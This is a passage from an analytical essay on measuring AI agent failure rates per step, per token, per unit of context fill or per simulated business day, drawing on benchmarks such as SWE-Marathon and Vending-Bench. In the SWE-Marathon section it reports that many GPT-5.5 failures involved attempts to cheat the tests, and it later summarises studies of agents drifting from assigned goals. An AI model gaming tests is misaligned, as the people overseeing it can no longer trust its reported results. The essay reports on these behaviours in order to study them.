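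Another argument for counting tokens is that they measure thinking. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that a language model spends a constant amount of computation on each token it writes. To spend more computation on a hard problem, it has to write more tokens. If every stretch of thinking is a chance to go wrong, the number of tokens written should measure exposure to failure better than the number of steps. The token count also hardly changes when a developer splits one call into two, since the model writes much the same text either way.

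This argument supports counting the text the model writes, but not counting a file again each time the scaffold resends it.

The tokens a model writes are probably not equally risky. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compares coding agents across programming languages and finds that they can use far more tokens in languages with little training data. Some of the extra tokens go to struggling with syntax rather than improving the algorithm. Agents also plan in code comments, write a prototype in Python before translating it, and polish solutions that already pass every test. Polishing probably carries a different risk per token than choosing an algorithm.

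### How resent context distorts the failure rate

Suppose that each step adds a tokens to the history. At step n, the model handles a new tokens and rereads the a(n − 1) tokens from earlier steps, which makes a·n in all. Adding up the steps gives the total number of tokens processed:

u = a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a·n(n + 1)/2 ≈ a·n²/2.

A run with ten times as many steps therefore processes about a hundred times as many tokens.

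Now let the hazard per step be constant at λ. At step n the token clock advances by a·n tokens, so the conversion rule gives a hazard per token of

h_u = λ / (a·n).

Since n ≈ √(2u/a), we can write everything in terms of tokens:

h_u ≈ λ / √(2·a·u), and S(u) ≈ e^(−√(u/s)), where s = a/(2λ²).

This is a Weibull curve with a shape of 1/2. The hazard per token falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the tokens processed so far, although the agent is exactly as likely to fail at step 100 as at step 1. With invented values of a = 2,000 and λ = 0.01, the figures are:

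| Invented example | Tokens handled at this step | Total tokens so far | Failures per step | Failures per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 20,000 | 0.11 million | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Step 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Step 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The rate per million tokens falls tenfold between step 10 and step 100. An analyst who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as a task goes on.

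This misleading decline occurs within every run, unlike the one Zhao traced to pooling tasks of unequal difficulty, so repeating the same task would reproduce it. Plotting the failures against steps, or against new tokens only, would remove the decline. The invented agent has five failures per million new tokens throughout.

A developer can also lower the failure rate per token processed without improving the agent. Splitting every call in two halves the size of each step and doubles the number of steps, which doubles a·n²/2. The agent still reads and writes the same new text and fails just as often, but its failure rate per token processed falls by half.

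In practice, growth is closer to linear because every call also carries a fixed opening of instructions and tool descriptions. If the opening has b tokens, the total is about b·n + a·n²/2. Tokens grow roughly in proportion to steps until the second term becomes larger than the first. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports figures that fit this pattern. When the experimenters cut a full specification of a coding task down to a plain description, agents took 16.4% more turns to succeed and used 29.7% more tokens. Growth in proportion to turns would have meant 16.4% more tokens, and growth with the square of turns would have meant 35.5% more. The observed figure is between the two and closer to the second, though longer turns could account for some of the increase.

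The distortion stops growing when the context reaches a cap. If the scaffold drops the oldest text to keep each call within 200,000 tokens, the hypothetical agent reaches this limit at step 100. Every later step processes 200,000 tokens, so the hazard stays at 0.05 per million tokens.

Where it levels off depends on the cap. With a limit of one million tokens, the same agent would level off at 0.01 per million, and it would look five times safer with the same 1% risk per step. (This assumes that a longer context doesn't itself make errors more likely, which it may.)

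Compaction produces a sawtooth instead of a level line. If the scaffold summarises the context down to 50,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the hazard jumps from 0.05 to 0.2 per million tokens after each summary and then declines again. This fourfold rise reflects only the drop in tokens per step. A summary can do harm by losing information, but we can't determine from this plot whether it did.

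### Tokens and failures in very long runs

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, in the programming language Rust. Another was to build a working clone of the chat service Slack. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every project five times, making 1,300 runs. Agents had between two and ten hours, depending on the project, and didn't know the limit. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the latest, so the pass rates are probably more out of date than the findings about how scaffolds use tokens.

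Desai and colleagues count both input and output tokens, including cached text. By this measure, the median run used 7.6 million tokens, the average was 27.2 million and the largest was 877 million. Across all runs, input came to 36.3 billion tokens and output to 192.7 million, so the models wrote about 0.5% of the total, the same share as in the invented run of 100 steps. Most of the rest was system prompts, tool definitions and old tool outputs that the scaffolds sent again.

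The totals depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open scaffold, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. If GPT-5.5 failed equally often per run in both scaffolds, its failure rate per token would be about twelve times as high in Terminus 2. Desai and colleagues conclude that token use should be reported for each pair of model and scaffold, and failure rates per token surely should be too.

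Some of the twelvefold gap may come from the agent's behavior rather than from how the scaffold keeps its history. Among 42 classified failures of GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, 24 involved an attempt to cheat the tests. Runs in which the agent tried to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same project. An agent that cheats early therefore processes few tokens per failure, which also raises its failure rate per token.

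#### Do runs with more tokens fail more often?

Difficult projects use more tokens and also fail more often, which would bias a simple comparison of long and short runs. To reduce this bias, Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each project by token use and then pooled the ranks. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. With about 260 runs in each fifth, this gap could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence against a large benefit from extra tokens than for any harm.

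A rate per token would be misleading here. The failure rates are almost the same, 88.7% and 91.7%, so dividing them by the tokens used would make the short runs look far more dangerous than the long ones.

The difference in token use between passing and failing runs varied by project. On a project to move a robot-control model from one machine-learning framework to another, passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing runs used 9.0 million. On a project to match two biological networks, the medians were 18.5 million for passing runs and 19.5 million for failing runs.

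Bai and colleagues found something similar on much shorter tasks. They ranked the four runs of each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the models more often went back to view and edit the same files. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2.

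As with steps, some of the exposure results from failing. Suppose two agents each fail 50 tasks out of 100 and use one million tokens on every success. On each failed task, the first gives up after 1.5 million tokens and the second after 3 million. Their failure rates are 0.40 and 0.25 per million tokens, so the second agent looks safer only because it uses more tokens when it fails.

#### Repeated calls, timeouts and compaction

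Some of the extra tokens come from agents repeating themselves. One Terminus 2 run made 877 identical tool calls in a row. In three of the five scaffolds, the pass rate fell steadily as the longest string of identical calls grew. It fell from 41.9% to 3.2% in Claude Code, and from a little over 10% to zero in both Kimi's and Google's command-line tools. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run with the same arguments, compared with 4% in Claude Code. The scaffold resends the history with each repeat, so a loop that adds almost nothing new can still use millions of tokens.

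Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify failures on ten of the projects. Of the 526 failures left after they excluded infrastructure crashes and unclear cases, 165 (31%) were timeouts. In a separate count of 83 wall-clock timeouts, 63 came from Terminus 2, which ran seven of the thirteen combinations. Desai and colleagues suggest that its repeated calls partly caused the timeouts. Because the limit was set in hours, fast and slow models also reach it after processing different numbers of tokens.

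Compaction was associated with failure in Terminus 2. None of the 71 scored runs that used the scaffold's summariser passed, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't use it. If the two groups had the same chance of passing, 71 failures in a row would happen less than once in 700 tries. But runs that reach the summariser tend to be long, and they may involve harder projects, models with smaller context windows or agents that are already stuck. Compaction is therefore a useful warning sign in this scaffold, but the result doesn't show whether the summaries caused any of the failures.

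### The argument that errors compound with every token

There is also a theoretical argument for a hazard per token. LeCun reasons that each token a model produces has some probability e of taking it outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

This is the p^N model for steps applied to tokens, which are much smaller, so an error rate of 1% per token would ruin half of all answers within about 70 tokens. The model assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the podcast. He still concluded in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign.

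Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that n in the error-compounding formula is the length of the output, excluding the prompt. Using an agent's total token count as n would overstate it by a factor of about 200 in the SWE-Marathon runs.

Even with the right n, the formula can't hold for agents at error rates like 1%. The average SWE-Marathon run wrote nearly 150,000 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, the probability of success would be below one in 10^600, yet some runs passed. For half of such runs to succeed, e would have to be about five in a million. Either models make fatal errors extremely rarely, or most of their errors are harmless or get corrected.

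There is direct evidence that models can correct their own errors. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant replied that this doesn't settle the related worry that the text may drift further from anything in the training data the more the model writes. The examples of self-correction refute the claim that errors can only accumulate, but they don't show how often agents recover. Miranda proposes measuring this by fitting both the formula and a model that allows recovery to success rates at different lengths, using a strict checker such as the one for the proof language Lean.

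### Do only a few tokens carry the risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that every token is equally risky. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. With a different error rate for each group, the formula becomes

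P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

They argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends mainly on k. A mistake at a key token, such as a wrong fact or logical connection, commits the model to a false premise, and it may then continue fluently and consistently. Errors therefore cluster instead of spreading evenly through the text.

Their main evidence that key tokens are rare is a study by Fang and colleagues, in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, success still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. The argument holds only if k grows more slowly than n. The invented figures below assume that e_key is 1% and e_non is zero.

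| Growth of key tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens | Success at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| k = 9% of n | 0.01% | practically zero |
| k = √n | 37% | 0.004% |
| k = 10 × ln n | 40% | 25% |
| k fixed at 100 | 37% | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues consider versions of the last three rows. They suggest that even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions, and they cite a method that compresses context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. This makes slow growth plausible for some texts, but less plausible for an agent building a payments system, because each new component requires its own decisions.

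The √n row gives a Weibull curve with a shape of 1/2. Re-sent context gives the same curve when the hazard per step is constant, so an analyst who plotted survival against total tokens and found this shape could mistake an effect of counting re-sent tokens for evidence that key tokens are becoming sparser. A fair test would have to count only the tokens the model wrote.

No one has yet run such a test in full. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their two-rate model as a synthesis of other people's findings. The predicted curves have not been fitted to data, because no one has measured k, e_key and e_non together on a single benchmark.

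A follow-up paper, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), examines five studies that others cite as proof that performance decays steeply with length. It concludes that performance in each study falls with something other than the number of tokens.

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 59% on three-digit numbers to 4% on four-digit ones. The answers are only slightly longer, but the number of intermediate products grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Even a constant, independent risk of error per product wouldn't explain the whole drop, since 59% accuracy at three digits would then imply about 39% at four.

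In a test by Kuratov and colleagues, the sharp decline in accuracy came from the number of facts a model had to combine. On questions that needed one fact, most models did well up to 4,000 tokens, and a system that first retrieved the relevant passages scored about 60% at any length. Karpinska and colleagues asked models to judge claims about whole novels. Accuracy was 59.8% when a single sentence held the evidence and 41.6% when the claim required understanding the whole book, but they did not report how accuracy changed with length. In the other two studies, the variables were the time a human would need and a limit on how much information a model can handle in one pass.

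This re-reading weakens the case for a fixed risk per token, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. More text often comes with more facts to combine and more decisions to make, and Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains a problem wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task. They also say their framework is untested on agents that use tools over millions of tokens. If it holds for those agents, failure rates should be measured per hard decision, but hard decisions can't be identified from the four categories on a provider's bill.

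## Context fill

Language models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, a problem known as context rot, so context fill is a plausible cause when an agent fails late in a run. Plotting failures against context fill would be a convenient way to estimate a hazard rate.

Context fill doesn't work as a time scale because compaction lowers it, and a time scale must never decrease. Some scaffolds compact near the context limit. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes others that compact after a fixed number of turns or tokens. Either way, the fill rises and drops repeatedly. In a scaffold that keeps only the latest messages, it rises once and then stays roughly level while the agent keeps working. A run can pass 100,000 tokens several times or stay there for hours, so we can't tell from the fill how much chance the run has had to fail.

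### Adding context fill to a hazard model

Context fill can still enter the analysis as a variable that changes during the run, which statisticians call a time-varying covariate. On a step clock, the simplest model is

λ_t = λ_0(t) × g(F_t).

The hazard at step t is λ_t = λ_0(t) g(F_t), where F_t is the context fill when the agent takes that step, λ_0(t) is the hazard the step would have with an empty context, and g(F_t) is the factor by which the fill multiplies it. A common choice is g(F) = e^(βF), which means every extra 1,000 tokens multiplies the hazard by the same factor. Li and colleagues fitted Cox models of this form to conversations, using changes in message content instead of fill.

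To fit a failure model that includes context fill, an analyst makes one row of data per step, containing the step number, the context fill and whether the run failed at that step. The analyst still has to choose steps, tokens or hours as the time scale for the baseline failure rate.

Suppose a hypothetical agent's context grows by 2,000 tokens per step. Its baseline hazard is 0.1% at every step, and its actual hazard doubles from that baseline with every 50,000 tokens of fill. When the context reaches 200,000 tokens, the scaffold compacts it to 50,000.

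| Invented run | Context fill (tokens) | Hazard at this step | Chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 100,000 | 0.40% | 90% |
| Step 100, then compaction | 200,000 | 1.60% | 58% |
| Step 101 | 52,000 | 0.21% | 58% |
| Step 125 | 100,000 | 0.40% | 54% |
| Step 175, then compaction | 200,000 | 1.60% | 34% |
| Step 176 | 52,000 | 0.21% | 34% |
| Step 200 | 100,000 | 0.40% | 32% |

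The run's context fill reaches 100,000 tokens three times. The hazard is 0.40% each time, but the chance of reaching that point without failing is 90% the first time, 54% the second and 32% the third. A survival curve plotted against context fill would therefore need three different values at 100,000 tokens.

### Why ordinary logs can't separate fill from steps

Suppose an analyst has logs of only the first 100 steps of each run. The context fill at step t is 2,000t tokens, so a hazard that doubles every 50,000 tokens also doubles every 25 steps. Models based on fill and on step number therefore fit these logs equally well.

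If the log hazard at step t is c + γt + βF_t, and context fill is F_t = at, then the log hazard equals c + (γ + βa)t. The data determine only the sum γ + βa, and more runs with the same a don't separate γ from β. Total tokens processed also rise with t, so a flexible baseline in t can reproduce their effect.

In principle, comparing runs whose contexts grow at different speeds would separate the two. But a context often grows quickly because the task is hard or the agent is lost, and either could raise the hazard by itself.

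Many runs never get past this first stretch. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and command-line tasks without compaction. The median run's context peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's limit is 1.05 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 200,000.

The two explanations do not make different predictions until the first compaction. For step 101 of the invented run, the fill model predicts a hazard of 0.2% and the step model 1.6%. But compaction also removes information, so a hazard that stayed high afterwards could mean either that fill never mattered or that the summary left out something important. This is one reason the summarised runs in SWE-Marathon, none of which passed, are ambiguous.

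A model keeps no memory between calls except what the scaffold puts in the context, so identical input carries the same risk of a bad output at step 5 and at step 500. Any apparent effect of step number must come from what the context contains, such as old mistakes or a longer list of things to track, or from the outside world, for example because the later parts of a task are harder. Experimenters therefore need to vary the amount of text, its content and the number of steps separately.

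| Manipulation | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled context | Fill at the start | Steps taken | Filler may be easier to ignore than real history |
| Edited history | Mistakes the model can see | Fill and step number | Edits may clash with the rest of the history |
| Forced reset | Fill, which drops | Steps taken and work saved outside the context | Information is lost |
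| Sliding window | Fill, which stays level | The sequence of steps | Older information disappears |
| Longer or shorter steps | Number of steps | Total work | Each step becomes harder or easier |

### Mistakes left in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used several of these manipulations on a very simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested, across a range of sizes, got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

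Researchers tested whether old mistakes cause new ones by rewriting a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer correct if the model added the right number to the total in its history, even if that total was wrong. Turn number and context length were practically the same in every version, but accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

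When the history contained no mistakes, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had got worse. For the large models, 100 turns of text did little harm unless it contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also tried a sliding window on Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer recent turns. A sliding window suits this task unusually well, because the task requires only the latest total from the history. The window removes old text and old mistakes together, so the result doesn't show which removal improved accuracy.

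Old mistakes stopped affecting Qwen3 models when the models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Newer models have replaced all the models in this study, and today's agents usually reason before they act, so the effect may be much weaker in them. It probably hasn't vanished everywhere, though. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave somewhat newer models a pre-written history in which the agent's goal switched at step 16. Most then drifted from their assigned goal, but GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

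### The same amount of text, different failure rates

An earlier study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), tested pre-filled context directly. A simulated stock trader had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its original one. Agents drifted more from the original goal after a longer temporary phase. When the experimenters replaced that phase with a single message repeating one token to the same length, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. The distance in tokens from the original instructions therefore explained little of the drift in these models, though a repeated token is easy to ignore, and the models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, which has since been replaced.

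*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured separate hazards for different kinds of mistake. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, kept a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning before its answers. At each step it had to number the record, add two integers and check whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

The model never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps on either machine. On the first machine, the model's hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. Part of the rise came from the task, because codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. False alarms on new codes rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740.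 Serval notes that the design can't separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The scaffold didn't keep old blocks in the history, so the median input at step 100 was only about 6,700 tokens, compared with 5,900 without the blocks. The model misnumbered records in all 20 runs on both machines, but its arithmetic errors didn't clearly change. A shorter block listing the codes already seen seemed to cause more misnumbering, with a hazard of 0.019 per step compared with 0.0071 for the longer block.

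A follow-up test over 200 steps gives the clearest evidence that fill alone predicts failure poorly. Serval kept the irrelevant block and added either an exact reminder of the last correct record number or a neutral sentence of the same length. The median input at step 100 was about 6,670 tokens in both cases. The model misnumbered records in 19 of 20 runs with the neutral sentence and in none with the reminder. A hazard model using only the step number and the fill would have predicted the same risk for both. A real scaffold often couldn't supply such a reminder, because it doesn't have the right answer.

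### Changing the size of a step

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, removed the agent's loop altogether. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to repeat one simple operation N times in a single reply, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. A constant, independent risk of error would give the p^N curve. The data ruled this out in all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, roughly following

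P(all N correct) = e^(−β_0 × N × α^(N−1)).

Here β_0 is the error rate per operation in the shortest problems, and each operation added to the problem multiplies the rate by α, which is greater than 1. Three other curves with a similar collapse fit about as well, so the evidence supports a rising error rate but doesn't favor this formula over the others.

The success rate fell to one half at between 7 and 344 operations, although the models can read 100,000 tokens or more. They still had room in their context windows, so measuring fill as a share of the limit would barely have revealed the problem. That share also changes when a provider raises the limit, even if the model reads the same text. A context of 32,000 tokens fills 16% of Claude Opus 4.5's window but only 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fill in tokens is therefore the better variable for the hazard model, and the limit matters mainly because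 it determines when compaction happens.

Hou and colleagues also split the work into pieces and prompted the model separately for each, which acts as a forced reset. On a task that involved multiplying strings of quantum-mechanical symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% chance of success at about 80 operations when the work was in one piece, 136 in two and 155 in three. The risk of failure therefore depended on how the operations were grouped as well as how many there were. Gemini 2.5 Flash made so many errors recombining the pieces that splitting gave it no such clear gain under the strictest scoring. These models have also been superseded.

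Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models the same operations in three ways. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 when models received one operation per turn with the full history, by 0.69 when they received one per turn with a shortened history, and by 0.40 when they received all the operations in a single prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives failure and the length of the context does not.

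Shortening the history also removed information that the models may have needed, so the steeper decline doesn't show that long contexts are harmless. With the single prompt, which took only one turn, success declined about as fast as it did over many turns. This suggests that the decline depends on the number of operations, which can differ from the number of passes through an agent's loop. Most of the models are also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

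Turns don't convert to operations at a fixed rate either. Sinha and colleagues held the total number of additions constant and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized ones. A conversion rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Fill in realistic tasks

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions for 15 office-style tasks the same and increased the text in the agent's surroundings, such as emails and course pages, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 15%. But the agents also had more to search through, and their tool calls increased with the text until it reached about 96,000 tokens, so steps and context fill again rose together.

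In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped GLM-4.7's web-search runs by length and by the share of steps in which the agent was making no progress. When that share was similar, longer runs more often ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that it doubted. Runs with a higher share also ended this way more often than others of similar length. We would expect this pattern if the amount of text and its content both matter, but harder questions could also produce some of it.

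### The risk added by compaction

Belcak and colleagues forced resets on two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither is now its maker's latest. They made the agents compact their contexts at thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens on six sets of long tasks. Accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A more extreme version of the test discarded the conversation after every action and kept only a written summary of the current state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, Opus 4.5's score went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 84.4% to 82.4%. Either how full the context was made little difference at these levels, or the benefits of a shorter context offset the harm from summarising. The results are weak evidence about contexts of 200,000 tokens, because few of the uncompacted runs came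 near that size.

Compaction did much more harm in *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run partway through and replaced its history with a summary. The agent then finished only 57% of the tasks on average, or 69% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of 12 models. The conditions were harsh because the summary had to be about a tenth as long as the history, and the agent was allowed no more actions than the original run had left, so it had little room to repeat work.

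The damage also depended on the type of task. In web searches, the success rate fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% at three quarters. In coding, it rose from 64% to 86%, although the history to be summarised grew in both cases. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a coding agent's progress is saved in the files it edits, while much of what a search agent has found exists only in the context.

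A hazard model therefore needs a separate term for compaction, and probably a different one for each type of task. *Slipstream* (2026) found that when a bad summary throws an agent off course, the first sign usually appears within a few steps. One reasonable extension is

λ_t = λ_0(t) × e^(βF_t + γE_t + δC_t),

where E_t is the number of uncorrected mistakes still visible in the context, and C_t is 1 for the first few steps after a compaction and 0 otherwise. If compaction multiplied the hazard of the invented agent by ten for five steps, its hazard at step 101 would be 2.1%. The step after compaction would then be riskier than the one before it, even though the fill had dropped by three quarters.

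Compaction can also change the number of steps. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving the agents with a fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Such extra steps enlarge the denominator of a per-step failure rate.

Xia and colleagues' results show how far this can distort a comparison. On a set of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 answered 34% of questions correctly with its full history, using an average of 28 tool calls. With summaries, it answered 49% correctly, using an average of 63. The share of runs that ended in giving up or in a doubtful wrong answer fell from 58% to 1%, but the share that ended without any answer rose from zero to 42%. Failures per question fell by less than a quarter, while failures per tool call fell by about two thirds, mostly because the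 agent made more calls.

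## Simulated business days

Someone who hands a shop to an agent will want to know how many days the agent can run it unattended. Rent is due every day however many tool calls the agent makes, so the owner can't read that number directly from a failure rate per step or per token. Several tests therefore have agents run a simulated business with its own calendar, which lets testers state failure rates per simulated day.

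### How the calendar advances

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool advanced simulated time by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, and another tool skipped to the next day. One 5-hour action therefore took as much simulated time as 60 5-minute actions.

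A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The messages included automatic reminders to carry on, so a message is not the same as a step. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 real hours. If 100 simulated days (2,400 hours) pass in that time, the simulation runs 240 to 480 times faster than real time. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 222 days, which would be roughly 530 to 1,070 times faster if the run took the same 5 to 10 hours.

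The speed also varies within a run. An agent that skips to the next day can move the calendar forward many hours in the few seconds a model call takes. If it replies without calling a tool, the calendar doesn't move. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began to write that it would use a tool instead of calling it, and it made no working tool call for about the last 1,300 of its 2,000 messages. Those messages make up about two thirds of the run when time is measured in messages, but no simulated time passes during them. An agent stuck like this can't go bankrupt, because the next daily fee never falls due.

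### Two clocks, two rankings

Backlund and Petersson recorded the simulated day on which each model stopped making sales, and also gave that day as a share of all the simulated days in the run. Dividing the day by the share gives the approximate length of the run. The scores are nearly two years old and newer models have replaced all of those tested, but the results are a clear example of two time scales ranking models differently.

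| Agent | Days until sales stopped | Share of simulated days | Implied run length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 124 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 107 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 97 |
| Human, one run | 67, still selling | 100% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 129 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% | 90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 158 |
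| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 62 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro kept selling for more simulated days than Gemini 1.5 Flash (25 against 15), but for a much smaller share of its run (15.8% against 42.4%). This is because Gemini 2.0 Pro's run continued for about 130 days after its last sale, compared with only about 20 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The order of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also reverses between the two measures.

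The figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro are weaker evidence than they look because they probably come from a single run, although each model was supposed to have five. Its average and worst net worth are both $273.70, and its average and lowest sales are both 118 units. The human's figures match in the same way because there was only one human run.

The share measures how much of the simulated calendar had passed when sales stopped, not how much of the 2,000-message budget the agent had used. Converting it to messages would have Gemini 2.0 Pro stopping after about 316 messages and Gemini 1.5 Flash after about 848, but this would be correct only if every run used all its messages at a steady pace per simulated day, and they did not. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet run ended after 1,076 messages and about 18 simulated days, or roughly 60 messages a day, while a run that spreads 2,000 messages over 222 days uses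 about nine a day. Pace also changed within runs, and o3-mini had long periods in which it did little except skip to the next day.

The human played for five hours and was still making sales on day 67, so this run is censored. It would be a mistake to rank the human below GPT-4o mini, which averaged 71 days. In some runs, the models may also have still been making sales when they reached the message cap, so their averages may understate how long they could have continued.

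The end of sales is also hard to date. An agent may stop and then start again, so the last sale can only be identified afterwards. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent said at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that its delivery had arrived and then made some sales. A machine can also keep selling its remaining stock after the agent has given up, so the last sale may come days after the failure that brought sales to an end.

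### Did full memory cause the breakdowns?

The scaffold gave the model the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the input stopped growing once this memory was full. Backlund and Petersson reasoned that if growing input caused the breakdowns, sales should stop while the input was still growing. For seven of the nine models, the last sale came, on average, after the memory had filled, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it came 51 days after. Across the nine models, the average number of days until sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average number until the memory was full. They concluded that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

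They also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger memories did worse, which suggests that longer input may do some harm. But performance declined over time even with the smallest memory, so keeping the input short did not prevent the decline.

Averages for nine models, each from at most five runs, provide very little evidence. With nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.167 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81.

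A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full memory causes failure either. An agent that uses few messages per simulated day will take many days both to fill its memory and to reach its hundredth mistake. The two times can therefore be correlated when measured in days, even if neither affects the other. Measuring both in messages would remove this source of correlation.

The average stopping day doesn't show how the risk of failure changes within a run. Of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs, one did well and four failed within a few days without selling anything. Five runs that all stopped on day 15 would have had the same average. The actual runs suggest a high risk at the start that later falls, while five stops on day 15 would suggest a risk that rises sharply around the second week. An analyst needs the stopping day of every run, including the censored ones, to distinguish these patterns.

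### What the business calendar gets right

The best argument for counting simulated days is that many business duties and risks follow the calendar. In Vending-Bench, a fee is due daily, emails arrive overnight and goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. Failures usually began with a delivery. On the morning of the expected date, the agent assumed its goods had arrived, although they could come later that day. It tried to restock, got an error and strayed from its task. The chance of making this mistake depends on the number of deliveries, which tracks days more closely than tokens.

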